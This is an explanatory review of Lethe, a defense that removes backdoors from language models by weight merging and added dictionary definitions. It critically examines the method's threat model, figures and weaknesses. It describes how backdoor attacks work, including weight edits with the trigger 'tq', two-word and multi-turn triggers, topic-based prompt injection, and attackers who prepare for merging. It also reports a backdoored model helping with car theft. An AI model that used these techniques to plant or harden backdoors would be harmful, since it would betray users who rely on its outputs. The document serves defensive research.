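# Lethe: removing backdoors from language models by knowledge dilution

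## The threat, the attacks and what the defender needs

Lethe is a method for removing backdoors from large language models. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker has trained or edited into a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a combination of words or a topic. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Many defenses only detect backdoors, which leaves the user with a suspect model and no remedy. Lethe aims to remove or disable the backdoor, which is called purification, so that the user can keep the model. It merges the suspect model's weights with those of a copy trained on trusted data, and it adds dictionary definitions of the input's keywords to each prompt.

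### Publication history

Chen, Sun and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Wuhan University in China, posted *Lethe* to the preprint server arXiv on 28 August 2025. USENIX Security, a major academic conference on computer security, accepted the paper for 2026, and the conference version adds a test on a newer model. The team released its code on GitHub and deposited it in the research archive Zenodo on 17 December 2025.

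The conference's list of artifacts, secartifacts' *Results*, shows that Lethe has an "Artifacts Available" badge but not the badges for code that evaluators have run or results they have reproduced. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* require the availability check for every accepted paper but make the other two optional, so the missing badges are not evidence that Lethe failed those checks. However, the conference's evaluators have not confirmed the paper's results.

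Five of Lethe's eight authors had already published its design in November 2024, in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024). That version merged a suspect model with a clean-trained one and added text to the prompt. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the added text, in some cases to contradict the suspect model's own answer. Lethe uses neutral dictionary definitions instead.

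### Attack success rate and clean data accuracy

Lethe reports every result as two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, so the defender wants a low ASR. Clean data accuracy (CDA) is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly or well.

Suppose an attacker has taught a classifier of film reviews to answer "positive" whenever a review contains a certain word. A tester inserts the word into 200 negative reviews and gets "positive" 190 times, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. The test leaves out positive reviews because even a model without the backdoor would answer "positive" to them. On 1,000 ordinary reviews the model is right 910 times, so its clean data accuracy (CDA) is 91%. If purification lowers the ASR to 3% and the CDA to 90%, it has disabled nearly all of the backdoor while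 reducing accuracy by one percentage point. Both measures are needed because a model that answers "negative" to everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

For a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of triggered inputs D_p for which the model M outputs the attacker's target ỹ, or ASR = (1/|D_p|) · Σ 1[M(x) = ỹ], where 1[M(x) = ỹ] is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues' formula divides by the number of clean inputs instead, which appears to be a misprint.

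### The threat model

Lethe is designed for a user who lacks computing power and sends a pretrained model and training data to an outside service. The service fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for the user's task, and sends it back, possibly with a backdoor. Chen and colleagues assume that a malicious service has complete control of this process. It can alter the data, the training procedure or the weights, and it may know how Lethe works and prepare for it. Their three examples of such a service are a cloud host working for a customer, a contractor working for a firm, and an external laboratory that lends its processors to a research team.

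To apply Lethe, the user must hold:

- The weights of the returned model. Access through a query interface is not enough, because merging changes the weights.
- The original pretrained model, from which the user trains the clean model.
- Trusted data for the task, by default about 10% of the training set. For one of the test datasets, Emotion, that comes to 1,600 of 16,000 examples.
- One GPU. The authors ran their experiments on an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB of memory.

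The user should already have the trusted data, since they still have the files that went to the service. If those files may be contaminated, the paper proposes having GPT-5 write 1,600 new examples from five that a person has picked. In the paper's one test of this, on Llama-2, the purified model had an ASR of 6.7%, compared with 3.1% using real data, and a CDA of 86.2%, compared with 92.9%.

The defender needs the original model, which some users may not have. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that assumptions such as access to a clean reference model do not hold in real-world use. A user who outsourced the fine-tuning has the original by definition. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have no trustworthy version of its base, or may not know what the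 base was.

The hardware requirement also fits poorly with the premise. The user outsources training because they lack computing power, yet they need a GPU that can fine-tune a model of the same size. In the *Lethe* artifact, the example commands for training the backdoored and clean models have nearly the same settings, apart from the poisoning options. Both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training two small matrices per layer and leaving the original weights frozen. With a dataset as small as Emotion, the user could have done all the training without the service. The arrangement makes more sense when the full dataset is so large that the user has enough computing power for only a tenth of the work.

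An attacker can plant a backdoor with few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

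The attacker in those experiments is an outsider who slips text into a dataset, and Souly and colleagues call the practical feasibility of doing this to fine-tuning data "less well studied". A service that runs the whole training job already controls the data. It is unclear whether any service has used that control to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues argue that this is plausible because small or new providers may lack integrity controls, and they describe their threat model as a worst case.

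Lethe assumes that the corruption happened at the service, so its threat model excludes backdoors from pretraining, the main subject of the poisoning experiments. Such a backdoor would already be in the original model, and the clean model starts from that same model.

### The eight attacks

The Lethe paper tests the defense against eight published attacks. The descriptions and settings below follow Chen and colleagues' account of those attacks.

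ROME, MEMIT and BadEdit edit a model's weights directly. ROME and MEMIT were first used to change facts in a model, and they assume that certain feed-forward layers store associations between a subject and what the model says about it. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row, to the weights of such a layer. Roughly, the row responds to the subject and the column supplies the new answer, so other inputs pass through almost unchanged. The same operation installs a backdoor when the "subject" is a meaningless string ("tq" in these tests) and the "answer" is a label the attacker chooses. MEMIT makes many such edits at once and spreads them over several layers, such as layers 13 to 17 of GPT2-XL. BadEdit (Li et al., 2024) adapts this approach for backdoor attacks and needs only about 15 sample texts to tie a rare token to the attacker's output.

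CBA, the composite backdoor attack of Huang and colleagues (2023), poisons the training data to plant a backdoor that requires several trigger words at once. The authors poisoned 10% of the examples, using two ordinary adverbs, "instantly" and "frankly", as triggers. In their examples, one word is in the instruction and the other is in the text to be classified. When both are present, the model answers "joy" on the emotion task or "positive" on the film reviews. One word alone should do nothing, so people are unlikely to discover the backdoor by accident.

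Layerwise weight poisoning (LWP) dates from 2021 and comes from another team led by a researcher named Li. It also uses combinations of tokens as triggers, but its main feature is that it places the backdoor in the lower layers, near the input. Later fine-tuning changes those layers least, so a defender who only trains the model further may leave the backdoor in place.

The remaining three attacks target conversational models by poisoning their training examples. In AutoPoison, the attacker puts a sentence, such as an order to mention McDonald's, before a normal instruction and asks another language model to respond. The attacker then adds the fluent answer, which contains the planted content, to the data for instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests. VPI, or virtual prompt injection, ties a hidden instruction to a topic. If the topic is Joe Biden, the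 model answers any question about him as though it included the attacker's instruction. DTBA, which Hao, Yang and Lin published in 2024, spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. A user might mention a bank in one turn and robbery in another, and only the combination makes the model give harmful help.

Chen and colleagues class VPI and DTBA as "triggerless" because no fixed string sets them off, although the topic or scenario is still a trigger in the broader sense. A defender who filters for odd strings can catch "tq" but not an ordinary question about a politician.

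### Datasets, models and the judge

The tests cover two classification tasks and two tasks in which the model writes freely.

| Dataset | Task | Size | Attacks | Counts toward ASR | Counts toward CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label film reviews positive or negative | 6,900 training, 1,800 test | CBA, BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT, LWP | The attacker's label | The correct label |
| Emotion | Assign one of six emotions to Twitter messages | 16,000 training, 2,000 test | CBA, BadEdit, ROME, MEMIT, LWP | The attacker's label | The correct label |
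| Chat-Backdoor | Respond in a conversation | 10,000 training, 100 test | DTBA, AutoPoison, VPI | An answer GPT-4o rates harmful | An answer GPT-4o rates good |
| HumanEval | Write Python functions | 164 problems | VPI | Code containing the planted line `print("pwned!")` | Code that passes all unit tests at the first attempt |

The tested models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, dates from 2019, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, from 2021. Llama and Llama-2, with 7 billion each, appeared in 2023. The newest of the five main models, from January 2025, is labeled DeepSeek-R1 but is not the full-size system. The *Lethe* artifact links to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family that DeepSeek trained on the full-size model's output. The conference version also tests Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, but only against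 CBA on the Emotion dataset. None of the tested models exceeds 13 billion parameters, and the leading open models of 2026 are many times larger.

A program can check the answers for classification and code, but conversations need a judge, and the authors used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To measure CDA, they prompted it to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, then give a score of 0 or 1. To measure ASR, they showed it only the response and asked whether the text contained anything harmful, such as incitement to crime or hate speech.

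That second prompt suits DTBA, which is designed to draw out harmful help, but fits the other two chat attacks less well. A planted brand name or a slanted opinion of a politician doesn't meet the judge's definition of harmful, so a working backdoor could go uncounted. Chen and colleagues describe all three chat attacks as producing harmful responses, and they may have changed what the attacks plant, but the artifact points to VPI's original data for steering sentiment.

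The small test set also limits precision. With 100 conversations, a measured ASR of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Each yes-or-no verdict should move the rate by a full percentage point, but the published figures include 9.5% and 0.5%, so they presumably come from 200 answers or an average of two runs.

Comparing the chat results with those in the 2024 preprint raises a more serious doubt. For GPT2-XL, Llama and Llama-2, all 18 figures after purification (three models, three attacks and two measures) are identical in both papers. But in 2024 Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to judge the answers and to write the text they added to the prompts, and their default merging formula was different. It is hard to believe that three changes of procedure left every number the same to half a point. More likely, Chen and colleagues carried the old figures over, in which case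 the chat results for these three models came from the 2024 method, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers.

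## Merging the suspect model with a clean one

Lethe's first step, internal dilution, merges the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. To make the clean model, the defender fine-tunes the original pretrained model on trusted data and folds the trained LoRA matrices into its weights. Merging weakens the attacker's changes because only the suspect model contains them.

### Training the clean model

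The defender starts from the same pretrained model that went to the outside service. Training uses the usual objective for language models, raising the probability of each token in the correct answer to each trusted example. For each frozen weight matrix W₀, LoRA learns a correction ΔW = B·A, the product of two small matrices. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the two small matrices hold about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero when training begins.

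The example command in Chen and colleagues' repository trains Llama-2 at rank 64 for four passes through the data and stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each to save memory. It updates the matrices once per 128 examples, so a clean set of 1,600 examples gives only about 50 updates in total. They argue that this light training is enough because the clean model only has to counteract the backdoor, not perform the task as well as possible.

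After training, the defender replaces each W₀ with W₀ + B·A. This restores the original architecture, so every weight in the clean model has a counterpart in the suspect model. Adding B·A before merging also ensures that the corrections are averaged correctly. If the defender averaged two models' A matrices and B matrices separately, the product would mix one model's A with the other's B and would not equal the average of the two corrections.

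### Four ways to merge

Let θ̃ stand for the suspect model's weights, θ̂ for the clean model's and θ₀ for the pretrained ones. The parameter t, between 0 and 1, sets how much the clean model contributes. Linear merging is a weighted average:

θ_merge = t · θ̂ + (1 − t) · θ̃

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), Lethe's default, uses different factors:

θ_merge = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ̃ + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ̂

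Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as arrows from the same origin. If the arrows have equal length, the midpoint of a straight line between their tips is closer to the origin than either tip. SLERP moves along an arc instead, which preserves the length.

At t = 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees, SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 30° / sin 60° = 0.577, whereas linear merging multiplies each by 0.5. If both vectors have length 1, the linear midpoint has length 0.866 and the SLERP midpoint has length 1. The two methods converge as the angle shrinks, and at 10 degrees the SLERP factors are 0.502.

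Two fine-tuned versions of one base model are usually much closer than that, because most of each weight comes from the base. If fine-tuning moved each model by 1% of the base's length, in unrelated directions, the angle between them would be about 0.8 degrees and the factors would be 0.50001. SLERP at t = 0.5 is therefore almost the same as plain averaging for Lethe's purpose.

The paper also tests TIES and Passthrough. TIES takes each model's changes from the pretrained weights and keeps only the largest. Where the two models' changes have opposite signs, it keeps the larger one. It then adds a scaled average of the remaining changes to the pretrained weights. Passthrough builds a model from whole, unaltered layers of either source, so the result can have more or fewer layers than the originals.

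Chen and colleagues merged their models with MergeKit, an open-source toolkit, but they do not state the value of t. According to the instructions in their archived artifact, the merging settings are in a configuration file, with an example file for each of the four methods, so anyone reproducing the results should check t there. FusionBench, another merging toolkit, sets t to 0.5 for SLERP by default. That value is a reasonable starting point, but Chen and colleagues may have used a different one.

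### Why merging can disable a backdoor

Each model consists of the pretrained weights plus a change, so plain averaging gives the pretrained weights plus half of each change. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the pretrained model. The attacker's training raises it to 0.90 in the suspect model because this helps the trigger work, while the clean model's training leaves it at 0.80. The average is 0.85, so half of the attacker's change remains. If the weight instead matters for the ordinary task, both models may have raised it to 0.90, in which case the average is also 0.90. More generally, linear merging keeps a fraction 1 − t of any change found only in the suspect model.

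The defender fine-tunes the clean model before merging so that the merged model retains knowledge of the task. Averaging the suspect model with the untouched pretrained model would halve the backdoor just as well, but it would also halve what the suspect model has learned about the task. Fine-mixing, a 2022 defense that Chen and colleagues cite, reverses the order by mixing the backdoored weights with the pretrained ones and then fine-tuning the mixture on clean data.

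Halving the backdoor's change to the model can disable the backdoor completely, because a classifier outputs only the answer with the highest score. Suppose the model scores "sadness" 4 points above "joy" for a sad message, and the trigger adds 6 points to "joy". The backdoored model answers "joy". If merging halves the trigger's effect to 3 points, "sadness" still scores higher and the attack fails. The effect may also shrink by more than half. If one layer detects the trigger and a later layer turns that signal into the attacker's answer, halving both changes leaves roughly a quarter of the effect.

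However, a strong backdoor can survive merging. A trigger that adds 10 points to "joy" still adds 5 after halving, which is enough to overcome a lead of 4. The defender can't infer this margin from an ASR of 100% before merging, which shows only that the trigger worked every time. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* reports that models encode backdoor associations redundantly, which could make a trigger stronger than it needs to be.

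### Earlier results with plain averaging

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to propose merging as a defense against backdoors. Their main method averages n models equally, which shrinks the changes unique to each model to 1/n of their size. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on film reviews from SST-2 and poisoned 20% of the training data. They tested five attacks, with triggers ranging from rare words to a particular sentence structure.

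Averaging a backdoored BERT with one benign model left a large part of every backdoor in place. The ASR had been between 81.5% and 100%, and it fell only to between 34.7% and 66.1%. Adding more models helped, even when those models had backdoors of their own:

| Attack | ASR without defense | Averaged with one benign model | Average of all five backdoored models and one benign model | Benign model alone |
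|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is above zero because even a benign model makes mistakes, and some attacks rewrite the text in ways that make it harder to classify. Arora and colleagues treat these figures as an approximate lower limit for any defense. The average of six models comes within about 10 percentage points of that limit for every attack and still classifies about 93% of ordinary reviews correctly.

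Chen and colleagues object to this approach because a defender may not have five other models with the same architecture and task. Lethe requires only one other model, which the defender trains. But the BERT results suggest that one clean model may not be enough, so Lethe's own tests of merging are important.

### Merging without the added definitions

Chen and colleagues also tested merging alone, without adding definitions to the prompt. The ASR fell below 10% in 48 of the 50 classification results, which cover five models, five attacks and two datasets. The two exceptions were on Emotion against CBA, the attack that requires two trigger words, where merging cut the ASR from 100% to 12.9% for Llama-2 and from 98.9% to 13.0% for GPT-J. In conversations, the highest remaining ASR was 17.0%, down from 75.0%, for the multi-turn attack DTBA on the DeepSeek model.

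On SST-2, merging with one clean model left an ASR of at most 9.1%, whereas at least 34.7% remained in the BERT experiments. Differences in the models and attacks may explain the gap. Lethe may also give the clean model more than half the weight, which would leave less of the backdoor. The value of t therefore matters for comparing the two methods and for reproducing Lethe's results.

Merging often improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. For Llama-2 on Emotion, CDA rose under all five attacks, including from 70.9% to 83.0% under the editing attack ROME. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clean model corrects distortions introduced by the poisoning. But the gain may have little to do with backdoors, since *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites several studies in which merging independent fine-tuned models for the same task improved performance. The edited models' low starting accuracy may also have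 left more room for the clean model's training to help.

Merging did not always preserve accuracy. After the BadEdit attack on the older Llama model, merging alone lowered CDA on SST-2 from 66.2% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing randomly between two labels. A defender should therefore hold some trusted examples out of the clean model's training data and test the merged model on them.

### How much the choices matter

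#### Merging method

Chen and colleagues compared the four merging methods on Llama-2 under nine combinations of attack and dataset. They summarized the results with a defense score, the harmonic mean of CDA and 1 − ASR, on a scale of 0 to 100. Linear merging and SLERP both scored 91.4, Passthrough 91.0 and TIES 87.4. TIES did worst against BadEdit on Emotion, with an ASR of 22.5% and a CDA of 52.6%. Against DTBA it left an ASR of 36.5%, hardly lower than the 38.0% without a defense. The team suspects that TIES trims away useful knowledge along with the small changes.

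There is a problem with the Llama-2 figures for linear merging. Seven of the nine pairs of ASR and CDA match the main results for the older Llama model, apart from a difference of 0.1 percentage points in one CDA value, and only the two CBA results differ. A different model, merged in a different way, would be very unlikely to give the same figures seven times. More likely, results for the older Llama ended up in the Llama-2 column.

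Eight of the nine SLERP pairs match the main Llama-2 results for the complete defense to within 0.1 percentage points, so the SLERP figures include the effect of the added definitions. The exception is DTBA, which has an ASR of 17.0% here and 8.0% in the main results. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about merging methods, and it doesn't show how merging performs without the added definitions.

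The team chose SLERP partly because they found linear merging unstable across models, but they compared the two methods on only one model. Based on the formulas, the two methods should also produce nearly identical models at the same t. A defender could reasonably use either and spend the effort on choosing t.

#### LoRA or full fine-tuning

The clean model can also be trained with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Chen and colleagues compared this with LoRA for two attacks on Llama-2, using the Emotion dataset. Against CBA, the ASR after Lethe was 3.1% with LoRA and 4.8% with full fine-tuning. Against BadEdit, it was 5.2% with LoRA and 1.7% with full fine-tuning. CDA differed by at most one percentage point between the two methods. These results give no clear reason to spend the extra computation on full fine-tuning, although two attacks on one model are too few to establish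 that the methods are equivalent.

#### Amount of clean data

The team varied the clean share of the training data from 5% to 80%, testing CBA on Emotion and DTBA on conversations. For Emotion, this meant 800 to 12,800 examples. The attack success rate fell as the share grew, and the team chose 10% to balance protection against training compute.

The results do not include the accuracy of the clean model alone. This omission is important because the clean model is trained on trusted data and should not contain the service's backdoor. If it were nearly as accurate as the merged model, the defender could use it and discard the suspect one. This becomes more likely as the clean share of the data grows, and at 80% the defender would have done most of the training they outsourced. Anyone applying Lethe should measure the clean model's accuracy before merging.

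#### Synthetic data

Training the clean model on examples written by GPT-5 still removed most of the CBA backdoor on Emotion. Chen and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those with real data, but the purified model made nearly twice as many errors on ordinary messages as it did with real data. It was also less accurate than the undefended backdoored model, which had a CDA of 91.3%. Synthetic data seems adequate for removing the backdoor when real data isn't available, but it preserves accuracy poorly.

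*Plato's Form*, a later paper by largely the same team (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), lists clean data for the user's task among the "unrealistic side information" that existing defenses require. This criticism concerns a service that purifies many customers' models, whereas Lethe's user still has the original training files.

### Attackers who anticipate merging

An attacker who expects the defender to merge in a clean model can prepare for it. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the attacker trains a clean model of their own and subtracts it from the backdoored one. When the defender later adds clean knowledge, it should then partly cancel against what the attacker took away. The team applied this to CBA on Emotion for all five main models:

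| Model | Ordinary CBA, no defense | Ordinary CBA, after Lethe | Prepared CBA, no defense | Prepared CBA, after Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 3.6% | 96.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-J | 98.9% | 8.9% | 87.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama | 99.7% | 4.8% | 70.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2 | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 100.0% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

The preparation raised the ASR after defense for every model. On Llama-2 it rose about fivefold, from 3.1% to 15.3%, although Lethe still stopped most of the attacks. Chen and colleagues write in both versions of the paper that Lethe lowers the ASR of the prepared attack "from 99.70% to 8.59%", but the 99.70% is for the ordinary attack on Llama. The ASR of the prepared attack fell from 70.7% to 8.6%.

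This is a fairly mild test of the defense. If the attacker subtracts exactly the change that the defender's clean model will later contribute, averaging cancels that change but still halves the backdoor, which the subtraction did not strengthen. The subtraction may also have been small. Removing clean knowledge should lower accuracy, yet the CDA of the prepared Llama-2 model was 92.5%, slightly above the 91.3% of the ordinary backdoored model. The Lethe experiments do not include a harder test, in which the attacker trains the backdoor to withstand halving.

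Merging can even activate a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Lethe's, describes backdoors that don't respond to their trigger until the model is merged with others. Lethe's published evaluation predates that paper and includes no attack of this kind.

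## Adding word definitions to the prompt

Lethe's second step, external dilution, changes the model's input instead of its weights. The defender merges the models once, but a program has to add definitions to every prompt because nobody knows in advance which prompts contain a trigger.

### From input to definitions

Lethe picks keywords with TextRank, which scores a word by its links to other words, much as Google's PageRank scores a web page by the pages that link to it. *TextRank* (Mihalcea and Tarau, 2004) introduced the method as a way to extract keywords and important sentences without training. A method that needs no training suits Lethe, whose inputs range from film reviews to conversations.

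TextRank splits the input into words and builds a graph with one node for each distinct word. It links words that are next to each other or within a set distance. Every word starts with a score of 1, and the program then updates the scores repeatedly:

W(Vᵢ) = (1 − d) + d · Σ W(Vⱼ) / L(Vⱼ)

The sum covers every word Vⱼ that links to Vᵢ. L(Vⱼ) is the number of links out of Vⱼ, so each word divides its score equally among its neighbors. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, sets how much of a score comes from neighbors. The updates stop when the scores barely change or after a set number of rounds. Words that score above a threshold become the keywords.

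Take three different words in a row, A, B and C, with links in both directions between neighbors. A and C each receive half of B's score, while B receives all of theirs:

A = C = 0.15 + 0.85 · B/2

B = 0.15 + 0.85 · (A + C)

The scores are about 1.46 for B and 0.77 for A and C, so a threshold of 1 keeps only B. B scores highest only because it is in the middle. A word that recurs in a long text has more neighbors and tends to score higher, but short messages repeat few words. With five different words in a row, the middle three all score above 1. Which words are kept therefore depends on the threshold and linking distance, and Chen and colleagues state neither value in the paper.

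The program then looks up each keyword in WordNet, an English lexical database whose definitions people wrote. One of the test inputs from the Emotion dataset begins "i like to show the homeowners these catalogs" and ends in scraps of web-page code. The attacker has placed the trigger word "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. The program selects four keywords and retrieves these definitions:

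- "Homeowners": someone who owns a home.
- "Catalogs": a book or pamphlet that lists things.
- "Blank": a character that separates words in writing or printing.
- "Get": in sport, the return of a shot that seemed out of reach.

The model receives the instruction, the message and the definitions as one prompt. The first two definitions fit the message, the third explains a fragment of code, and the fourth gives the wrong meaning. Chen and colleagues list this input among the method's failures.

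The paper's formula puts the definitions before the input, but its pseudocode puts them after it. Anyone reproducing the results should check the order in the released code.

### Why definitions might weaken a trigger

Chen and colleagues argue that relevant, neutral text draws the model's attention away from the trigger. They chose definitions because these add information about words without changing the task.

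The argument is plausible because each attention head in a transformer distributes a fixed total of weight over the tokens in the prompt, so added words can take weight from the trigger. If the trigger has a raw weight of 90 and the rest of the prompt has 10, definitions that add another 10 reduce the trigger's share from 90% to 82%. If merging has already cut the trigger's raw weight to 10, the same definitions reduce its share from 50% to 33%. On this account, definitions should have little effect alone and more after merging. The paper includes no attention measurements, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

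The idea comes from research on knowledge conflicts, in which a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. According to Chen and colleagues, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a 2023 paper by Xie and colleagues, found that coherent and convincing evidence against a model's memory can correct its output, but left open whether this works for backdoors. The finding supports Lethe only indirectly, since a definition of "homeowner" doesn't contradict anything the model has learned.

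### The 2024 version

The method's November 2024 version, called "information conflicts", followed that research more closely. Chen and colleagues treated the backdoor as a firm belief and tried to challenge it. They asked the suspect model for an answer and for background information to support it. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the background to contradict the original. When the suspect model gave no useful background, as sometimes happened in classification, TextRank picked keywords and GPT-3.5 explained them.

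Using GPT-3.5 to contradict answers would also contradict correct ones, because the defender doesn't know which prompts contain a trigger. Dictionary definitions avoid this problem and don't require a second language model for every prompt.

In 2024 the team also checked whether the purified models were just relying on GPT-3.5. They gave GPT-3.5 the same tasks without examples. The purified models outperformed it by an average of 31.4 percentage points on Emotion and 11 points in conversations, so they were contributing knowledge of their own.

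Lethe kept TextRank and still joined the added text to the input. For classification inputs that already relied on keywords, the main change to this step was that the explanations came from WordNet instead of GPT-3.5. The change was larger for conversations if GPT-3.5 had usually written contradictions there.

### Definitions alone and after merging

Both versions of the paper report how well the added text works without merging. For the four models that appear in both, 51 of the 52 ASR results are the same after rounding. The exception is Llama-2 on the Emotion dataset under CBA, the attack with two trigger words. As with the chat results for the complete defense, the team probably reused the 2024 figures. If so, these figures don't measure the effect of definitions.

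The DeepSeek model was not in the 2024 version, so its results are the best evidence on the method as Lethe now describes it:

| Attack on the DeepSeek model | ASR, no defense | ASR, definitions alone | ASR, merging alone | ASR, both | CDA, merging alone | CDA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (Emotion) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| BadEdit (Emotion) | 100.0% | 91.8% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
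| ROME (Emotion) | 87.5% | 81.7% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| MEMIT (Emotion) | 98.3% | 93.3% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| LWP (Emotion) | 75.3% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| DTBA (chat) | 75.0% | 65.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| AutoPoison (chat) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
| VPI (chat) | 55.0% | 47.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% |

Definitions alone are not a usable defense. They made no difference against CBA on DeepSeek and lowered CBA's ASR on Llama-2 only from 100% to 98.2%. Across DeepSeek's ten classification results, they reduced the ASR by an average of 5.2 percentage points and never brought it below 66%.

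The definitions were more useful after merging. They lowered the ASR in all ten DeepSeek classification results, from an average of 5.4% to 2.9%, and raised CDA by about one point on average. Merging had already produced most of the reduction in ASR.

Definitions worked less well in conversations. They lowered the ASR by only one or two points against DTBA and VPI. Against AutoPoison, merging alone had already brought the ASR to zero, and adding definitions cut CDA from 92% to 79%. Definitions without merging also lowered CDA, from 93% to 84%, so the loss is probably not due to chance. A defender should test chat quality with and without definitions before using them.

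Definitions helped most for Llama-2 against CBA on Emotion, where they reduced the ASR from 12.9% after merging to 3.1%. In the same test in 2024, GPT-3.5's explanations had reduced it only from 12.5% to 11.3%. The team changed both the source of the text and its default merging method between the two versions, so the larger improvement may not be due to WordNet.

The added text sometimes appeared to make the defense slightly worse. For GPT-J against BadEdit on Emotion, the ASR rose from 7.6% after merging to 8.4% with the added text. The 2024 paper reports the same two figures, so the text probably came from GPT-3.5. The rise may be due to chance, since the test set has only 2,000 messages and Chen and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model picks its words partly at random.

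### Comparison with random and off-topic text

A longer prompt might weaken a trigger whatever the extra words are. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried two other additions on Llama-2: a string of random tokens, and a wistful sentence about a cup of coffee going cold. They present the coffee sentence as meaningful but not neutral. The rates for relevant explanations match those for added text without merging on the Emotion dataset, so the comparison appears to use the unmerged model:

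| Attack | Measure | Nothing added | Random tokens | Coffee sentence | Relevant explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | ASR | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| CBA | CDA | 91.3% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| BadEdit | ASR | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| BadEdit | CDA | 73.5% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 76.0% |
| ROME | ASR | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| ROME | CDA | 70.9% | 67.6% | 64.4% | 77.2% |

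The team concludes that the explanations work because they are neutral and relevant, not just because they lengthen the prompt. The differences in ASR are consistent with this but small. Relevant explanations lowered ASR by 1.5 to 4 percentage points more than the better of the two alternatives, and the attack still succeeded at least 93.8% of the time.

The differences in accuracy are larger for the two editing attacks, at 9.6 to 12.8 points. Chen and colleagues say the coffee sentence lowers accuracy by introducing a competing meaning, but this doesn't explain the whole pattern. Random tokens, which have no coherent meaning, lowered accuracy nearly as much under BadEdit, and neither addition lowered it under CBA.

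The BadEdit and ROME figures for relevant explanations also match the 2024 results, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote those explanations. The experiment used only one random string and one sentence, so it can't show how other irrelevant text would perform. A more useful test would compare the additions after merging, when definitions have most of their effect.

### Where the definitions fail

Chen and colleagues examined 20 failures of external dilution by hand. In seven, TextRank had chosen uninformative keywords. For example, in a message that mentioned feeling "the desperation in these sequences", it picked "really" and "feel" but missed "desperation". In five more, the keywords were good but WordNet supplied the wrong meaning, as with "get" in the message about catalogs. In the remaining eight, the keywords and definitions were both appropriate, but the backdoor still worked.

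Some of these failures look fixable. "Get" and "feel" are verbs in the two messages, but the program defined both as nouns, which suggests that it ignores parts of speech when it looks up a word. A defender could label the parts of speech first and exclude common words such as "really". Even perfect keywords and definitions would not fix the eight unexplained failures, which make up 40% of the sample.

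The pseudocode also does not prevent TextRank from choosing the trigger itself. If TextRank chose "frankly", the definition would repeat the trigger in the prompt. This may not matter, but Chen and colleagues do not discuss it.

### A case that merging did not fix

In one conversation, a user asked the DeepSeek model, which had a DTBA backdoor, which car is the easiest to steal, and it answered. After merging, it still listed types of car that are easy to steal. It refused only when the program also added definitions of "car" and "steal" to the prompt. Chen and colleagues credit the factual content of the definitions, a different explanation from distraction.

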